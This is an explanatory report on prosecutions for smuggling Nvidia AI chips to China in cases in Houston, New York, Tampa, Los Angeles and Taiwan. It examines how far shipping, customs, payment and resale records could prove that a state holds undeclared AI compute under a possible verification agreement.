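# What AI chip smuggling cases show about proving undeclared compute from shipping, payment and resale records

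## The cases, the records and what has to be proved

AI chip smuggling is the unlicensed export of advanced computer processors to a country whose access the exporting state restricts. The cases prosecuted so far concern processors designed by the American company Nvidia, which middlemen allegedly bought by giving a false destination and then sent on to China. Since 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged people with taking part in this trade. Because the trade is hidden, they have had to build their cases largely from the orders, shipping papers, bank transfers, serial numbers and messages that an ordinary purchase leaves behind.

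A file of that kind could one day help show that a state holds undeclared AI chips. Researchers have studied how states might check one another's compliance with limits on training the largest AI models, which would be hard to do unless states reported the chips they hold. A state that suspected another of not reporting all its chips might have little evidence except purchase records. No treaty today requires any state to declare its AI chips, so nobody has yet had to argue such a case in court, and the smuggling prosecutions are the closest existing example.

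### Chips, servers and hidden stocks

In this report, an AI chip is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. These chips are called GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because the design grew out of hardware for drawing images on a screen. Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300, which recur in the court papers, are all chips of this kind. Freifeld reports for Reuters that H100s can be used to train large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and in the development of self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, so owning them doesn't show what they are used for.

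Chips are seldom shipped singly. Manufacturers usually mount eight of them on one large circuit board, a baseboard, wired so that they can exchange data quickly. A server is the complete machine built around that board, with ordinary processors, memory, network connections and a power supply. One "unit" on a customs form can therefore be one chip or eight. In February 2025 federal agents stopped a consignment in Atlanta whose papers misdescribed it. CyberScoop calls the contents GPU baseboards; Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* gives 32 chips for what is evidently the same seizure, which would make four boards of eight. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 a server and,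 at eight chips to a server, $35,000 a chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, explains why a hidden stock of chips would matter to an agreement. It focuses on large-scale compute, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, because rules at that scale can reach frontier development without intruding on smaller projects. It argues that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave the restrained party behind. A state that declared half its chips and secretly trained a model on the rest would gain an advantage over states that kept to the agreement. Verifiers therefore have to confirm both that the declared uses are what the state claims and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in a hidden data centre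 or in a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

The smuggling cases are large enough to matter here. At the price in that purchase order, $300 million buys a little over 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 chips, which is in the range of thousands that Baker and colleagues care about. The estimate is rough because other models cost more or less, and it doesn't show whether one user ever held that many chips.

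The outline of what states would have to declare is clearer than the detail. In Baker and colleagues' framework, "declared" means self-reported, preferably through technology that lets an inspector confirm a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. For large-scale uses of compute, states would report which models their developers trained, with what data and code, and how those models did on any tests the agreement required. They would also have to account for the use of known AI data centres and satisfy other states that no hidden ones exist. This last requirement implies a declaration of chips, because nobody can tell whether any are missing without a list of what there should be. Because rules of this type apply only to large-scale compute, a few hundred smuggled chips would not break them on their own, though they would count as part of a larger scattered collection.

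Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They mention purchase records only as something an intelligence service might gather. But inspectors can fit a tap or a meter only to a machine they know about, and the first sign of an undeclared machine may be the record of its sale.

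### The export rules

The American prosecutions rest on export law. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced licence requirements for sales to China of advanced AI chips and machines containing them. On 17 October 2023 it replaced a test based on the speed of the links between chips with one based on performance density, roughly the computing power that a chip packs into its area, which brought less capable chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The A100, H100, H200 and B200 all fell under the rules for China. The extension did not cover Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, however, so a seller could ship an H100 server to Kuala Lumpur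 without a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The gap closed on 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect that requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

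During most of the schemes, then, a buyer who falsely stated that the goods would stay in Malaysia did not need a forged licence. The goods could leave the United States with their papers in order, and the offence lay in the difference between the stated destination and the real one.

Export law can also change between a shipment and the announcement of a case. According to The Wire China, by the time the Justice Department announced its Houston case, the government was allowing exports to China of the same model that made up many of the smuggled chips. A smuggling charge depends on the rule in force on the day of shipment. A duty to declare would cover a chip whether or not its owner had bought it legally, so an accusing state would have to separate smuggled chips from lawful ones that the other side had already reported.

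### The prosecutions

The larger figures in these cases include hardware not known to have reached China, so a state trying to count chips inside another country can use only the smaller ones. In New York, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer, since identified in the press as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million of servers went to China, over a few weeks in the spring of 2025, but press accounts often give only the larger figure. In the Houston case, the $160 million in the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* includes attempted exports; prosecutors put the value of what reached China at about $50 million,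 according to Covering Katy News. In Tampa, agents broke up two of the four alleged exports before they were complete, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

The earliest American case in the table concerns ALX Solutions. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced the arrest of two people for allegedly sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China. The most recent concerns Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, and is described in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men over chips allegedly meant for China by way of Thailand, a case described in Townhall's opinion column *Donald Trump Understands Real Power* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged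 Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Taiwan's prosecutors have indicted nine people. Singapore has also brought fraud charges over server sales.

| Case | Dates | Alleged size | Alleged route | Latest reported stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles (Geng, Yang) | Purchases August 2023 to July 2024 | Tens of millions of dollars; over 200 H100s from one supplier | Declared for Singapore and Japan, sent to China | Complaint and arrests, August 2025 | Justice Department; Freifeld |
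| Janford Realtor, Tampa (Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen) | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; over $3.89 million in transfers from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Indictment and four arrests, November 2025 | Justice Department |
| Houston, "Operation Gatekeeper" (Hsu, Gong, Yuan) | Hsu: October 2024 to May 2025; the others: from November 2023 | At least $160 million, exported or attempted (Hsu) | Hsu: Singapore and Malaysia; Gong: US warehouses, under a false brand | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial as of early 2026 | Justice Department; Covering Katy News; The Wire China |
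| Super Micro, New York (Liaw, Chang, Sun) | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | United States, Taiwan, a Southeast Asian company, China | Sun pleaded guilty, autumn 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty, due in court 3 May 2027; Chang at large | Justice Department; EconoTimes |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Charged March 2026 | Chips worth millions of dollars, sought from a California company | Thailand | Complaint, March 2026 | Townhall |
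| Keelung, Taiwan (nine defendants) | Charged August 2026 | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which entered China | To China | Indictment, 24 August 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles (Lui) | Payments in 2024 | Over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Indictment and arrest, autumn 2026 | Justice Department; Los Angeles Times |

If a row ends with an arrest or a plea from 2025 or early 2026, the case may have progressed since then.

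### What a complaint, an indictment, a plea and a verdict are worth

The stages in the table carry very different weight as evidence. A criminal complaint is the quickest way to open a federal case. An investigator swears to a written statement of the facts before a magistrate judge. The judge decides only whether there is probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. A Commerce Department agent attested to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, one of the Houston defendants, by telephone on 2 December 2025, and police had Gong in custody the next day (Justice Department, 2025). The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* against his co-defendant Benlin Yuan uses the standard form, in which the agent vouches for the facts "to the best of my knowledge and belief".

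An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutor's evidence in private and vote on whether it shows probable cause. More people have looked at the evidence by then, but the defence has had no chance to answer it. In a footnote to its announcement of the New York indictment, the Justice Department tells readers to treat every fact described there as an allegation.

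In a plea agreement, the defendant pleads guilty to named charges, normally accepts a written account of what he did, and may hope for a lighter sentence. Alan Hao Hsu, in Houston, pleaded guilty under such an agreement in October 2025. Willy Sun, the broker in the New York case, pleaded guilty to four counts, one more than the March indictment had charged. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the added count was conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that Sun must also give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. A good reason to believe such admissions is that they come from people who were inside the scheme and who harm themselves by making them. But prosecutors negotiate the wording, the defendant has something to gain from pleasing them, and nobody has cross-examined him. The admission also binds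 only the person who makes it, so Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder charged alongside Sun, is still presumed innocent.

A verdict is the finding of a jury, or sometimes of a judge alone, after a trial at which both sides have called and questioned witnesses. A conviction at trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. This is the only one of the four stages at which a defence lawyer can ask the keeper of a shipping record how it was written and who could have altered it. A judgment, the court's formal entry of conviction and sentence, can follow a plea as well as a verdict. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that a federal court in California sentenced a defendant in June 2026 to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. An outsider could infer little from that sentence about the strength of the underlying records without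 knowing whether it followed a plea or a verdict.

### The records and who holds them

The procurement trail is the set of records a purchase leaves behind. Most are ordinary commercial documents, but a few exist only because someone checked on the goods or filmed the people handling them.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and invoice | Model, quantity, price, name of buyer | Manufacturer or distributor; buyer |
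| End-user statement | The buyer's assurance of who will use the goods and where | Manufacturer's compliance staff; buyer |
| Packing list and waybill | Contents of the boxes, sender, stated destination | Exporter, carrier, and the freight forwarder who arranged the shipping |
| Export declaration | Description, value, classification, destination | Customs in the exporting state; exporter |
| Import and re-export entries | The same particulars on arrival and onward shipment | Customs in the transit state |
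| Bank transfers | Who paid whom, how much, when | Banks at each end and any in between |
| Serial numbers | The identity of each machine | Manufacturer; the label on the machine |
| Audit and inspection reports | What a visitor saw at a given address | Manufacturer; exporting government |
| Messages and warehouse video | Instructions, plans, faces | The participants' phones; warehouse owners |
| Resale and leasing contracts | Where the goods went after the first buyer | Companies in the transit state; the final user |

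In the Lui indictment, as the Los Angeles Times summarises it, prosecutors cite a purchase order for the 27 servers and a packing list recording their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Taken alone, these documents describe a lawful sale to Malaysia. The case depends on an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Documents written for officials tend to match the declared story, and contradicting them takes a record written for another reason or by someone with no stake in the deal.

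Access to a record depends on who holds it. American investigators can compel a manufacturer in California or a bank in New York to hand over its files, but they need another government's cooperation to get customs entries and leasing contracts in Malaysia or Thailand. The final user's records are in China, and in a treaty dispute the accused state would control access to them.

### Six steps of proof

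An accusation that a state holds undeclared AI chips, built from these records, breaks down into six things to prove.

1. The goods were AI chips. Invoices and serial numbers can settle this, unless someone has changed the labels or described the contents as ordinary computer parts, as prosecutors allege in Houston.
2. They left under a false destination. The export declaration and the end-user statement fix the declared destination; some other record has to contradict them.
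3. They reached the accused state. An onward shipment from the transit country, or a message about one, is the usual evidence.
4. A known number arrived. Purchase totals give a ceiling, and the gap between $2.5 billion bought and $510 million specifically traced in the New York case gives an idea of how far below it the provable figure can lie.
5. The chips are installed and running. The records of a sale stop at delivery.
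6. The state is responsible. The buyer may be a private company, and a company's conduct does not automatically count as the conduct of its government.

A smuggling conviction requires proof of only some of these. The prosecutor has to show that the goods were controlled and that the defendant knowingly took part in sending them without a licence, or in agreeing or trying to do so. The goods need not have arrived, and the Tampa indictment covers two exports that agents stopped. The prosecutor also doesn't need an exact count, and doesn't have to find the data centre or identify the ministry behind it. But the prosecutor does have to prove what a particular person knew, which the accusing state would not have to do.

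The treaty accusation requires proof of all six steps, because a gap in any of them leaves the accused state an innocent explanation. The chips might have stayed in Malaysia, they might be too few to matter, they might still be in crates, or a private firm might have bought them and hidden them from its own government. If each step were 90 per cent certain and independent of the others, all six would hold only about 53 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, since one frank message can support three of them at once, but commercial records give the least support to the last two. In the Lui case, an FBI official spoke of sales to the Chinese government. In the New York case, Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names the recipient as Alibaba, a private technology company, which denies having received the servers.

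## Shipping and customs records: the Houston case

Operation Gatekeeper, the American investigation behind the Houston case, has produced one of the fullest public accounts of AI chips moving from a seller towards China. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty, and the facts about his orders and first shipments come largely from his plea agreement. The details of chips being relabelled in warehouses around New York come mainly from two sworn complaints, one against Fanyue Gong and one against Benlin Yuan. Both men have pleaded not guilty, so the account of what they did is still an allegation. The complaints use labels such as "Houston Company-1" in place of company names, but The Wire China has identified several of the companies, including the seller, the computer maker Lenovo, and the customer behind Hsu's second order, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global. Nothing in the court documents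 indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

### Orders, end users and the first flight

Hsu founded his company, Hao Global, in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began placing orders for Nvidia chips from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* reports that it agreed to buy a total of 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000. Lenovo's order file is probably the best evidence in the case that the goods were AI chips, because a seller has to get the model and quantity right to be paid.

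But Lenovo had to rely on the buyer to identify the end user. The first order was for 60 H100 baseboards at $10.8 million, or 480 chips at $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, though the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, The Wire China reports. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so this lie let the order avoid export controls before anything shipped. Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the country unless the government licensed their export, which later helped to show that he knew the rule.

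In November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the boards, and his shipping papers described them as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News. An international courier collected them from Lenovo's distribution centre and took them to New York. They left for Singapore on 25 November, and the same courier then flew them to Hong Kong.

The shipment from the seller to Hong Kong is the best-documented part of the case. A waybill is the carrier's receipt for a consignment, and it lists the sender, recipient, destination, and number and weight of the boxes. The sender supplies the description of the contents, and Hsu's was false, but the carrier knows where it took the boxes. Because one company carried these from the seller's door to Hong Kong, an investigator can compare its delivery record with Lenovo's invoice and show that 480 AI chips went somewhere other than the declared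 destination. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to trace the chips further. The published accounts don't include a record of anyone in Shenzhen receiving them.

In the second order, a bank record contradicted the end-user statement. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million. He told Lenovo the end user was an AI company in Thailand. The matching amounts and the two-day gap connect Fortune Global, the Hong Kong company, to this order, which a general flow of money from China would not do. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wires through companies in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere. The US Attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according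 to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), so it could hardly have paid for the chips itself.

Hsu and Lenovo split the second order into three deliveries. The first was to be 32 baseboards, which Hsu tried to export through Atlanta, but Commerce Department agents stopped them on 24 February 2025. The Wire China's figure of 32 baseboards, or 256 chips, fits an order for 300 boards better than Covering Katy News's count of 32 chips. The shipment's papers misdescribed the goods, but CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* doesn't explain whether that prompted the stop or agents noticed it afterwards.

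### Into the New York warehouses

On 14 March 2025, eighteen days after the Atlanta stop, Hao Global scheduled another pickup at Lenovo's distribution centre. According to the Justice Department's complaint against Yuan, shipping records confirm that the GPUs reached a warehouse in New York the next day. An investigator can rely on this delivery record because Lenovo can identify the goods, the carrier can establish where they were delivered, and a single day leaves little time to swap them. But both addresses were in the United States, so the delivery alone is not evidence of an export.

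The logistics company that ran the warehouse received, stacked and forwarded freight for a customer in China. That customer's delivery orders typically listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork would normally include. An investigator with only these orders could count the pallets entering and leaving, but couldn't show that the ones leaving held what Lenovo had sold. The company also handled goods other than Hsu's purchases. Agents later found two bills of lading (receipts of the same kind as a waybill) in discarded packaging at its second warehouse, in New Jersey, and both named a retailer in Massachusetts as the seller.

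The delivery orders did include a "shipping mark", a code beginning with SD for each consignment. On 29 April a member of a group chat for relabelling workers posted a table listing two consignments, with marks in the same format, quantities, arrival dates and work dates. The next day Gong told the group to correct one entry to "SD20250425-SNC (3 pallets/30 units)", according to the Justice Department's complaint against him. The code connects the warehouse's orders to the people changing the labels, and the chat includes the quantity missing from the orders. If a unit was a baseboard, as agents infer, that consignment held 240 chips.

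One member of the chat asked for measurements so that two new labels would cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. The new labels carried the brand name SANDKYAN, which agents could not find in online searches. When agents examined the cartons in May, they found tape over the anti-tampering seals, new serial numbers and QR codes, and labels reading "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan". A border officer who opened one of these cartons would have found a board whose label matched the customs paperwork, and would have needed to recognise the hardware by sight to know anything was wrong.

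### Export declarations for "adapters"

The next record in the chain is the export declaration. An exporter, or a freight forwarder acting for it, must file one for any export worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. The declaration goes into US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Export System. The filer describes the goods and gives their classification number on the American control list, their licence status, their destination, and the American party to the sale. Knowingly giving false details is a federal crime, but a false description can stay in the system for months if nobody inspects the goods.

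That seems to have happened here. In May 2025 agents searched the database for filings by the New York shipping company that received all of the Chinese customer's freight from the warehouse. The company had been declaring exports of "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board" from 12 March until at least 13 May. In the filings, it claimed that the goods needed no licence, left the classification number blank, and gave an air-freight facility near Toronto's international airport as the final destination. Agents could find the whole series at once because they knew which company to search for, and could connect it to the GPUs because the wording matched the false labels in the warehouse.

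The filings for Canada named an American seller at an address in Colorado. The address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. Agents found no valid bank account or business activity for it. The contact person on its papers worked for a technology company in Shenzhen, and employees of the shipping company said an individual in Hong Kong was directing the shipments. Investigators could show from these details that the seller was a front, but they still had to show what was in the boxes and where the boxes had gone.

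The available records trace the goods no further than Toronto. The Wire China reports only that they were "likely" sent on from Canada to China. Yuan's complaint at one point describes the Canadian exports as having gone on to Hong Kong, but the paragraph it cites contains only the American filings and the false company. Neither complaint includes a Canadian import entry, a re-export entry or a waybill out of Toronto. Canadian customs or the airlines might have such records, and an accusing state would need one for every consignment it wanted to count as having arrived.

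The closest thing to a record of arrival is a bill of lading from the shipping company's exports between 11 and 16 March. It covers three pallets of "adapter groups" and names the Hong Kong logistics company as the consignee, the party due to receive the goods. The accompanying invoice and shipping instructions list 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Agents believe these were Nvidia GPUs because Hsu's goods had carried the same kind of false description. If each piece was a baseboard, there were 184 chips. The bill of lading is good evidence of where the sender wanted the goods to go, but a carrier's delivery record would be better evidence that they arrived.

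The dates also don't fully link Hsu's GPUs to the "adapter" exports. The GPUs arrived in New York on 15 March, but the "adapter" filings began on 12 March, so the first of them must have covered something else. The complaints don't give the exact day of the Hong Kong bill of lading, so the 23 pieces may or may not have come from the 14 March pickup. A prosecutor charging a conspiracy that ran for more than two years doesn't need to settle this, but a state trying to count chips does, because it might otherwise count the same boards twice, as Hsu's purchase and as an "adapter" export.

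An innocent shipment could have left almost the same papers. Suppose a small trading company with a rented desk in Denver sells unbranded circuit boards to a customer in Hong Kong and sends them by air through Toronto because the freight is cheaper. It puts its own brand on the cartons. It declares "adapter boards", claims that they need no licence, and leaves the classification number blank because ordinary parts are not on the control list and have no number. The warehouse lists pallets and weights on its delivery orders because it charges by them. Each of these choices is common enough on its own. Agents regard a blank classification number as a sign of possible diversion, but many honest filings would also have one.

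Shipping records could help show whether the boxes held adapters or baseboards. Small adapters would normally be packed by the hundred, so twenty-three pieces on three pallets is a strange way to ship them. Twenty-three baseboards at the price Hsu paid would be worth about $4 million, so a low declared value, or a large insurance policy on cheap parts, would reveal them. Neither complaint gives the declared value or the weight. Investigators presumably had both, but if a published file left them out, someone could reply that the boxes held what was listed on the label.

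### What the papers did not supply

Information from people filled most of these gaps. On or about 10 May 2025, two months after the "adapter" filings entered the customs database, agents received information that pallets of Nvidia GPUs bound for China were in the New Jersey warehouse. The public documents don't identify the source, though Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that someone had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". The same day, a representative of the logistics company told agents that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. He also gave them photographs of opened Nvidia products and the delivery orders with the SD marks.

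Two days later an undercover agent who spoke Mandarin spent about an hour in the warehouse and watched two men change the labels. One of them said it was for "export purposes" and declined to discuss it further. This man, "Engineer-1" in the complaints, later told agents that Gong had hired him for four or five such jobs and paid him in cash or by cheque. He had seen in the news and in online videos that Nvidia products like these could not go to China. His testimony has obvious weaknesses, since agents had arrested him for entering the country unlawfully, which gave him reasons to be helpful, and he didn't know where the boxes went after he left. His account is good evidence that someone was hiding what the goods were, but not of where they went.

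Three days after agents removed the goods, a member of the group chat added Engineer-1 to a second chat, whose title combined the name of the Hong Kong logistics company with "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". Its members pressed him for surveillance footage, licence plates and the name of whoever had ordered the removal. In Gong's complaint, agents treat this chat as showing that the Hong Kong company was the relabellers' client. The chat is stronger evidence than the consignee's name on the bill of lading, because the members were trying to recover their own property and had no reason to stage the chat for an investigator.

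The agents then let the owners keep believing that a thief had the goods. A man who had claimed the goods through a lawyer's letter offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return, but insisted on an inspection first. He also asked the agent to write a fictitious invoice so that an American company could justify the payment. Yuan allegedly organised the six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company in Virginia, a subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre firm. According to the Justice Department, a participant asked Yuan to make sure that the inspectors didn't mention where the goods were going or anything about "[our] end in China", and he replied "Alright". On 27 May the inspectors opened the boxes and checked the goods against photographs of Nvidia boards under SANDKYAN labels. The $1 million arrived in an account the government had set up in Houston, and the next morning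 agents detained the goods as three trucks came to collect them.

The most valuable evidence from this ruse was the inspectors' packing list, in which the owners had in effect confirmed what the goods were. The delivery orders and export declarations could not do this. According to Yuan's complaint, the list included 91 baseboards with H200 chips, 43 A100 modules, 14 cards, two complete servers and 29 motherboards. Agents counted 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards, 23 more baseboards that they couldn't identify because of the altered labels, and 31 servers. The 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified ones add up to the list's 43 A100 modules, so the relabelled boards were probably A100s. The 31 servers match the list's two servers and 29 motherboards.

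The list's "14 cards" correspond to 14 boxes of ten H200 units in the agents' inventory, so an analyst who took the list literally would miss 126 units. On one pallet, agents found an invoice for 100 H200s that named an Australian company as the buyer. A planning document that the group wrote afterwards mentions 100 H200 cards "belonging to another owner". The H200s in these two documents may or may not be among the 140 in the inventory.

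### Papers written after the event

After the group learned that the Commerce Department had the goods, its members allegedly began creating a purchase history for them. On 5 June one of Yuan's superiors circulated a document with several possible supply chains. In one, a Singapore company would have bought the equipment from an American supplier, sold it to a second Colorado company, and leased it to Yuan's firm. Another member explained how to fill in new end-user statements, with entries such as domestic use and "large-scale HPC [high-performance computing] simulation". According to a further document, the group still had no correspondence between the supposed parties and would need to write contracts, orders and invoices once it had chosen a story. The document also described the Colorado company as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website.

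A file of this kind might have looked complete, but its dates were the weak point. In the group's own summary, the orders ran from 3 March to 7 May and the deliveries from 30 April to 9 May. Yuan allegedly pointed out that if his firm became the customer, the "time is wrong" on some of the documents, and asked whether the manipulation wouldn't be "quite obvious". The forgers could write any contract between companies they controlled, but the supplier, the trucking firms and the warehouse already had dated records of the real transaction. Investigators can therefore check a tidy set of papers against dates in files that the parties couldn't edit.

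In a smaller consignment, one false set of papers replaced another within days. In late May an employee of Yuan's firm, who was cooperating with agents, reported that 85 A100 chips were in its Virginia office. Another participant had asked him to strip off the Nvidia labels. On 2 June a truck collected the chips, and he sent agents a photograph of the bill of lading. They followed the consignment to a New Jersey warehouse that handled only imports. The pallet there was labelled "contactor controllers" (parts for electrical switches), with papers for export to a company in Germany. An employee of the Shenzhen company had registered the German company using his Chinese passport. By 6 June, after the agents' visit, new papers described the same goods as "PCIE Modules", a type of connecting part, due to fly from Newark via San Francisco to a company in Taipei. The shipper was now the Massachusetts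 retailer, and a Singapore company had signed the end-user statements.

On 10 June agents opened all 26 boxes and found the 85 A100s, worth about $663,000. From the second set of papers alone, the shipment looked like a sale of ordinary components to Taiwan by an established American retailer, with signed assurances attached. The agents knew otherwise because an insider had told them which pallet to follow. An accusing state would rarely have an insider in another country's warehouse, and would not have the power to open the boxes.

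### Agreed, bought, seized and delivered

The public figures for the case run from $50 million to more than $160 million, and commentators often use them interchangeably. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that the network smuggled at least $160 million of chips out of the country, and CyberScoop reports that Hsu's company sold that amount to Chinese businesses. The Justice Department's wording was "exported and attempted to export". The department also announced that it had seized more than $50 million in GPUs, while MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) describes the same sum as Nvidia technologies and cash.

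| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $160.8 million | 7,032 chips that Hao Global agreed to buy | Click2Houston |
| At least $60 million | GPUs that Hao Global bought from Lenovo | Justice Department |
| $53 million | What Hao Global paid | Covering Katy News |
| About $100 million | Further exports that the authorities say they prevented | KEDT |
| Over $50 million | Hardware and cash seized across the whole operation | Justice Department; MLex |
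| About $50 million | Prosecutors' estimate of what reached China | Covering Katy News; Click2Houston |

The $100 million of prevented exports almost exactly equals the difference between what Hsu agreed to buy and what he bought. He probably never had most of these goods, and Lenovo may never have shipped some of them. A treaty accusation based on orders would therefore have overstated his purchases by a factor of more than two.

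Seizures of about $50 million and deliveries of about $50 million total $100 million, while the complaints put Hsu's purchases at $60 million or more. If that figure is close to the true total, much of the seized hardware must have come from other buyers. Some of it certainly did, because the seizures included A100s and Hsu's agreements covered only H100s and H200s. The seizures detailed in the published documents also fall short of the announced total. The New Jersey goods were worth $30.3 million and the 85 A100s about $0.7 million. The Atlanta boards would add roughly $6 million at Hsu's price, and the ransom $1 million, for a total of about $38 million.

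The number of chips that reached China is the hardest figure to establish and the one an accusing state would need most. At Hsu's average price of about $22,900 a chip, $50 million buys nearly 2,200 chips. The published accounts follow only one consignment as far as Hong Kong, the 480 chips of November 2024, and a bill of lading directs perhaps 184 more there. Together they total 664 chips, less than a third of the estimate. Prosecutors may well have waybills for the rest, since the complaints cite shipping records of Hsu's GPUs passing through Singapore and Malaysia to China, but they haven't published them. The Houston records contain almost no evidence of whether the chips are running or whether a state is responsible. KEDT reports that prosecutors did not speculate about whether foreign governments were involved or what anyone was doing with the chips.

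## Payment records: who paid and who was named as buyer

A smuggler can put any name on a shipping paper, but somebody has to pay for the chips, and a front company rarely has the money. Investigators therefore compare the payer in the bank records, the consignee on the shipping papers, and the end user that the buyer declared to the seller. In a simple honest sale, one company may be all three. If the declared end user is in Kuala Lumpur and the money comes from Shenzhen, an investigator has reason to ask what the company in Shenzhen was buying.

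They then compare dates and amounts. A front usually waits for its customer's money before paying the supplier, so one sum arrives and a similar one leaves soon afterwards. Any difference is the front's fee. The clearest published example is Hsu's deposit to Lenovo, which matched a wire from Hong Kong two days earlier. The three cases below show how the comparison works when the public evidence is less clear. Their facts come from a criminal complaint and two indictments, so they are allegations.

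### Three chip cases

Prosecutors compared payers with named buyers most directly in the case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), ALX sent a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The companies to which ALX supposedly exported the goods had not paid for them. ALX received its money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

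The forwarders' failure to pay is fairly weak evidence, because a freight forwarder moves goods for a fee and honest exporters often name one as consignee to clear the goods through customs. A payment from the declared customer would matter more, but in at least one sale that customer seems not to have existed. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025) reports that in 2023 ALX told Super Micro that the chips on an invoice for more than $28.4 million were for a company in Singapore. An American export control officer in Singapore couldn't confirm that the chips had arrived and found no such company at the listed address.

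However, the $1 million would cover less than 4 per cent of that invoice, and prosecutors haven't publicly matched it to any shipment. The BBC also found a website for ALX-Cloud, a cloud-computing business that describes itself as a subsidiary of ALX, so a defence lawyer could suggest that the Chinese companies were renting computing time. Service contracts and regular monthly payments would support that explanation, and bank transfers alone might not rule it out. Agents found better evidence of intent on Geng's and Yang's phones, in messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

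In the Tampa case, investigators could also compare the buyer's line of business with what it bought. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property transaction, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used the company to buy Nvidia chips, that Brian Raymond supplied some of the chips through his electronics company in Alabama, and that the group received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. A bank could mistake a transfer from China to a Florida property firm for payment for a house, though prosecutors haven't said the defendants chose the company for that reason.

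These transfers are also part of the charges. American law treats sending money into the country to promote certain crimes as money laundering, even if the sender earned it honestly. Ho faces nine money-laundering counts and Raymond seven, and all four defendants also face a conspiracy count. Each money-laundering count normally rests on a particular transaction, so prosecutors have presumably tied at least some payments to dates and amounts they are ready to defend in court.

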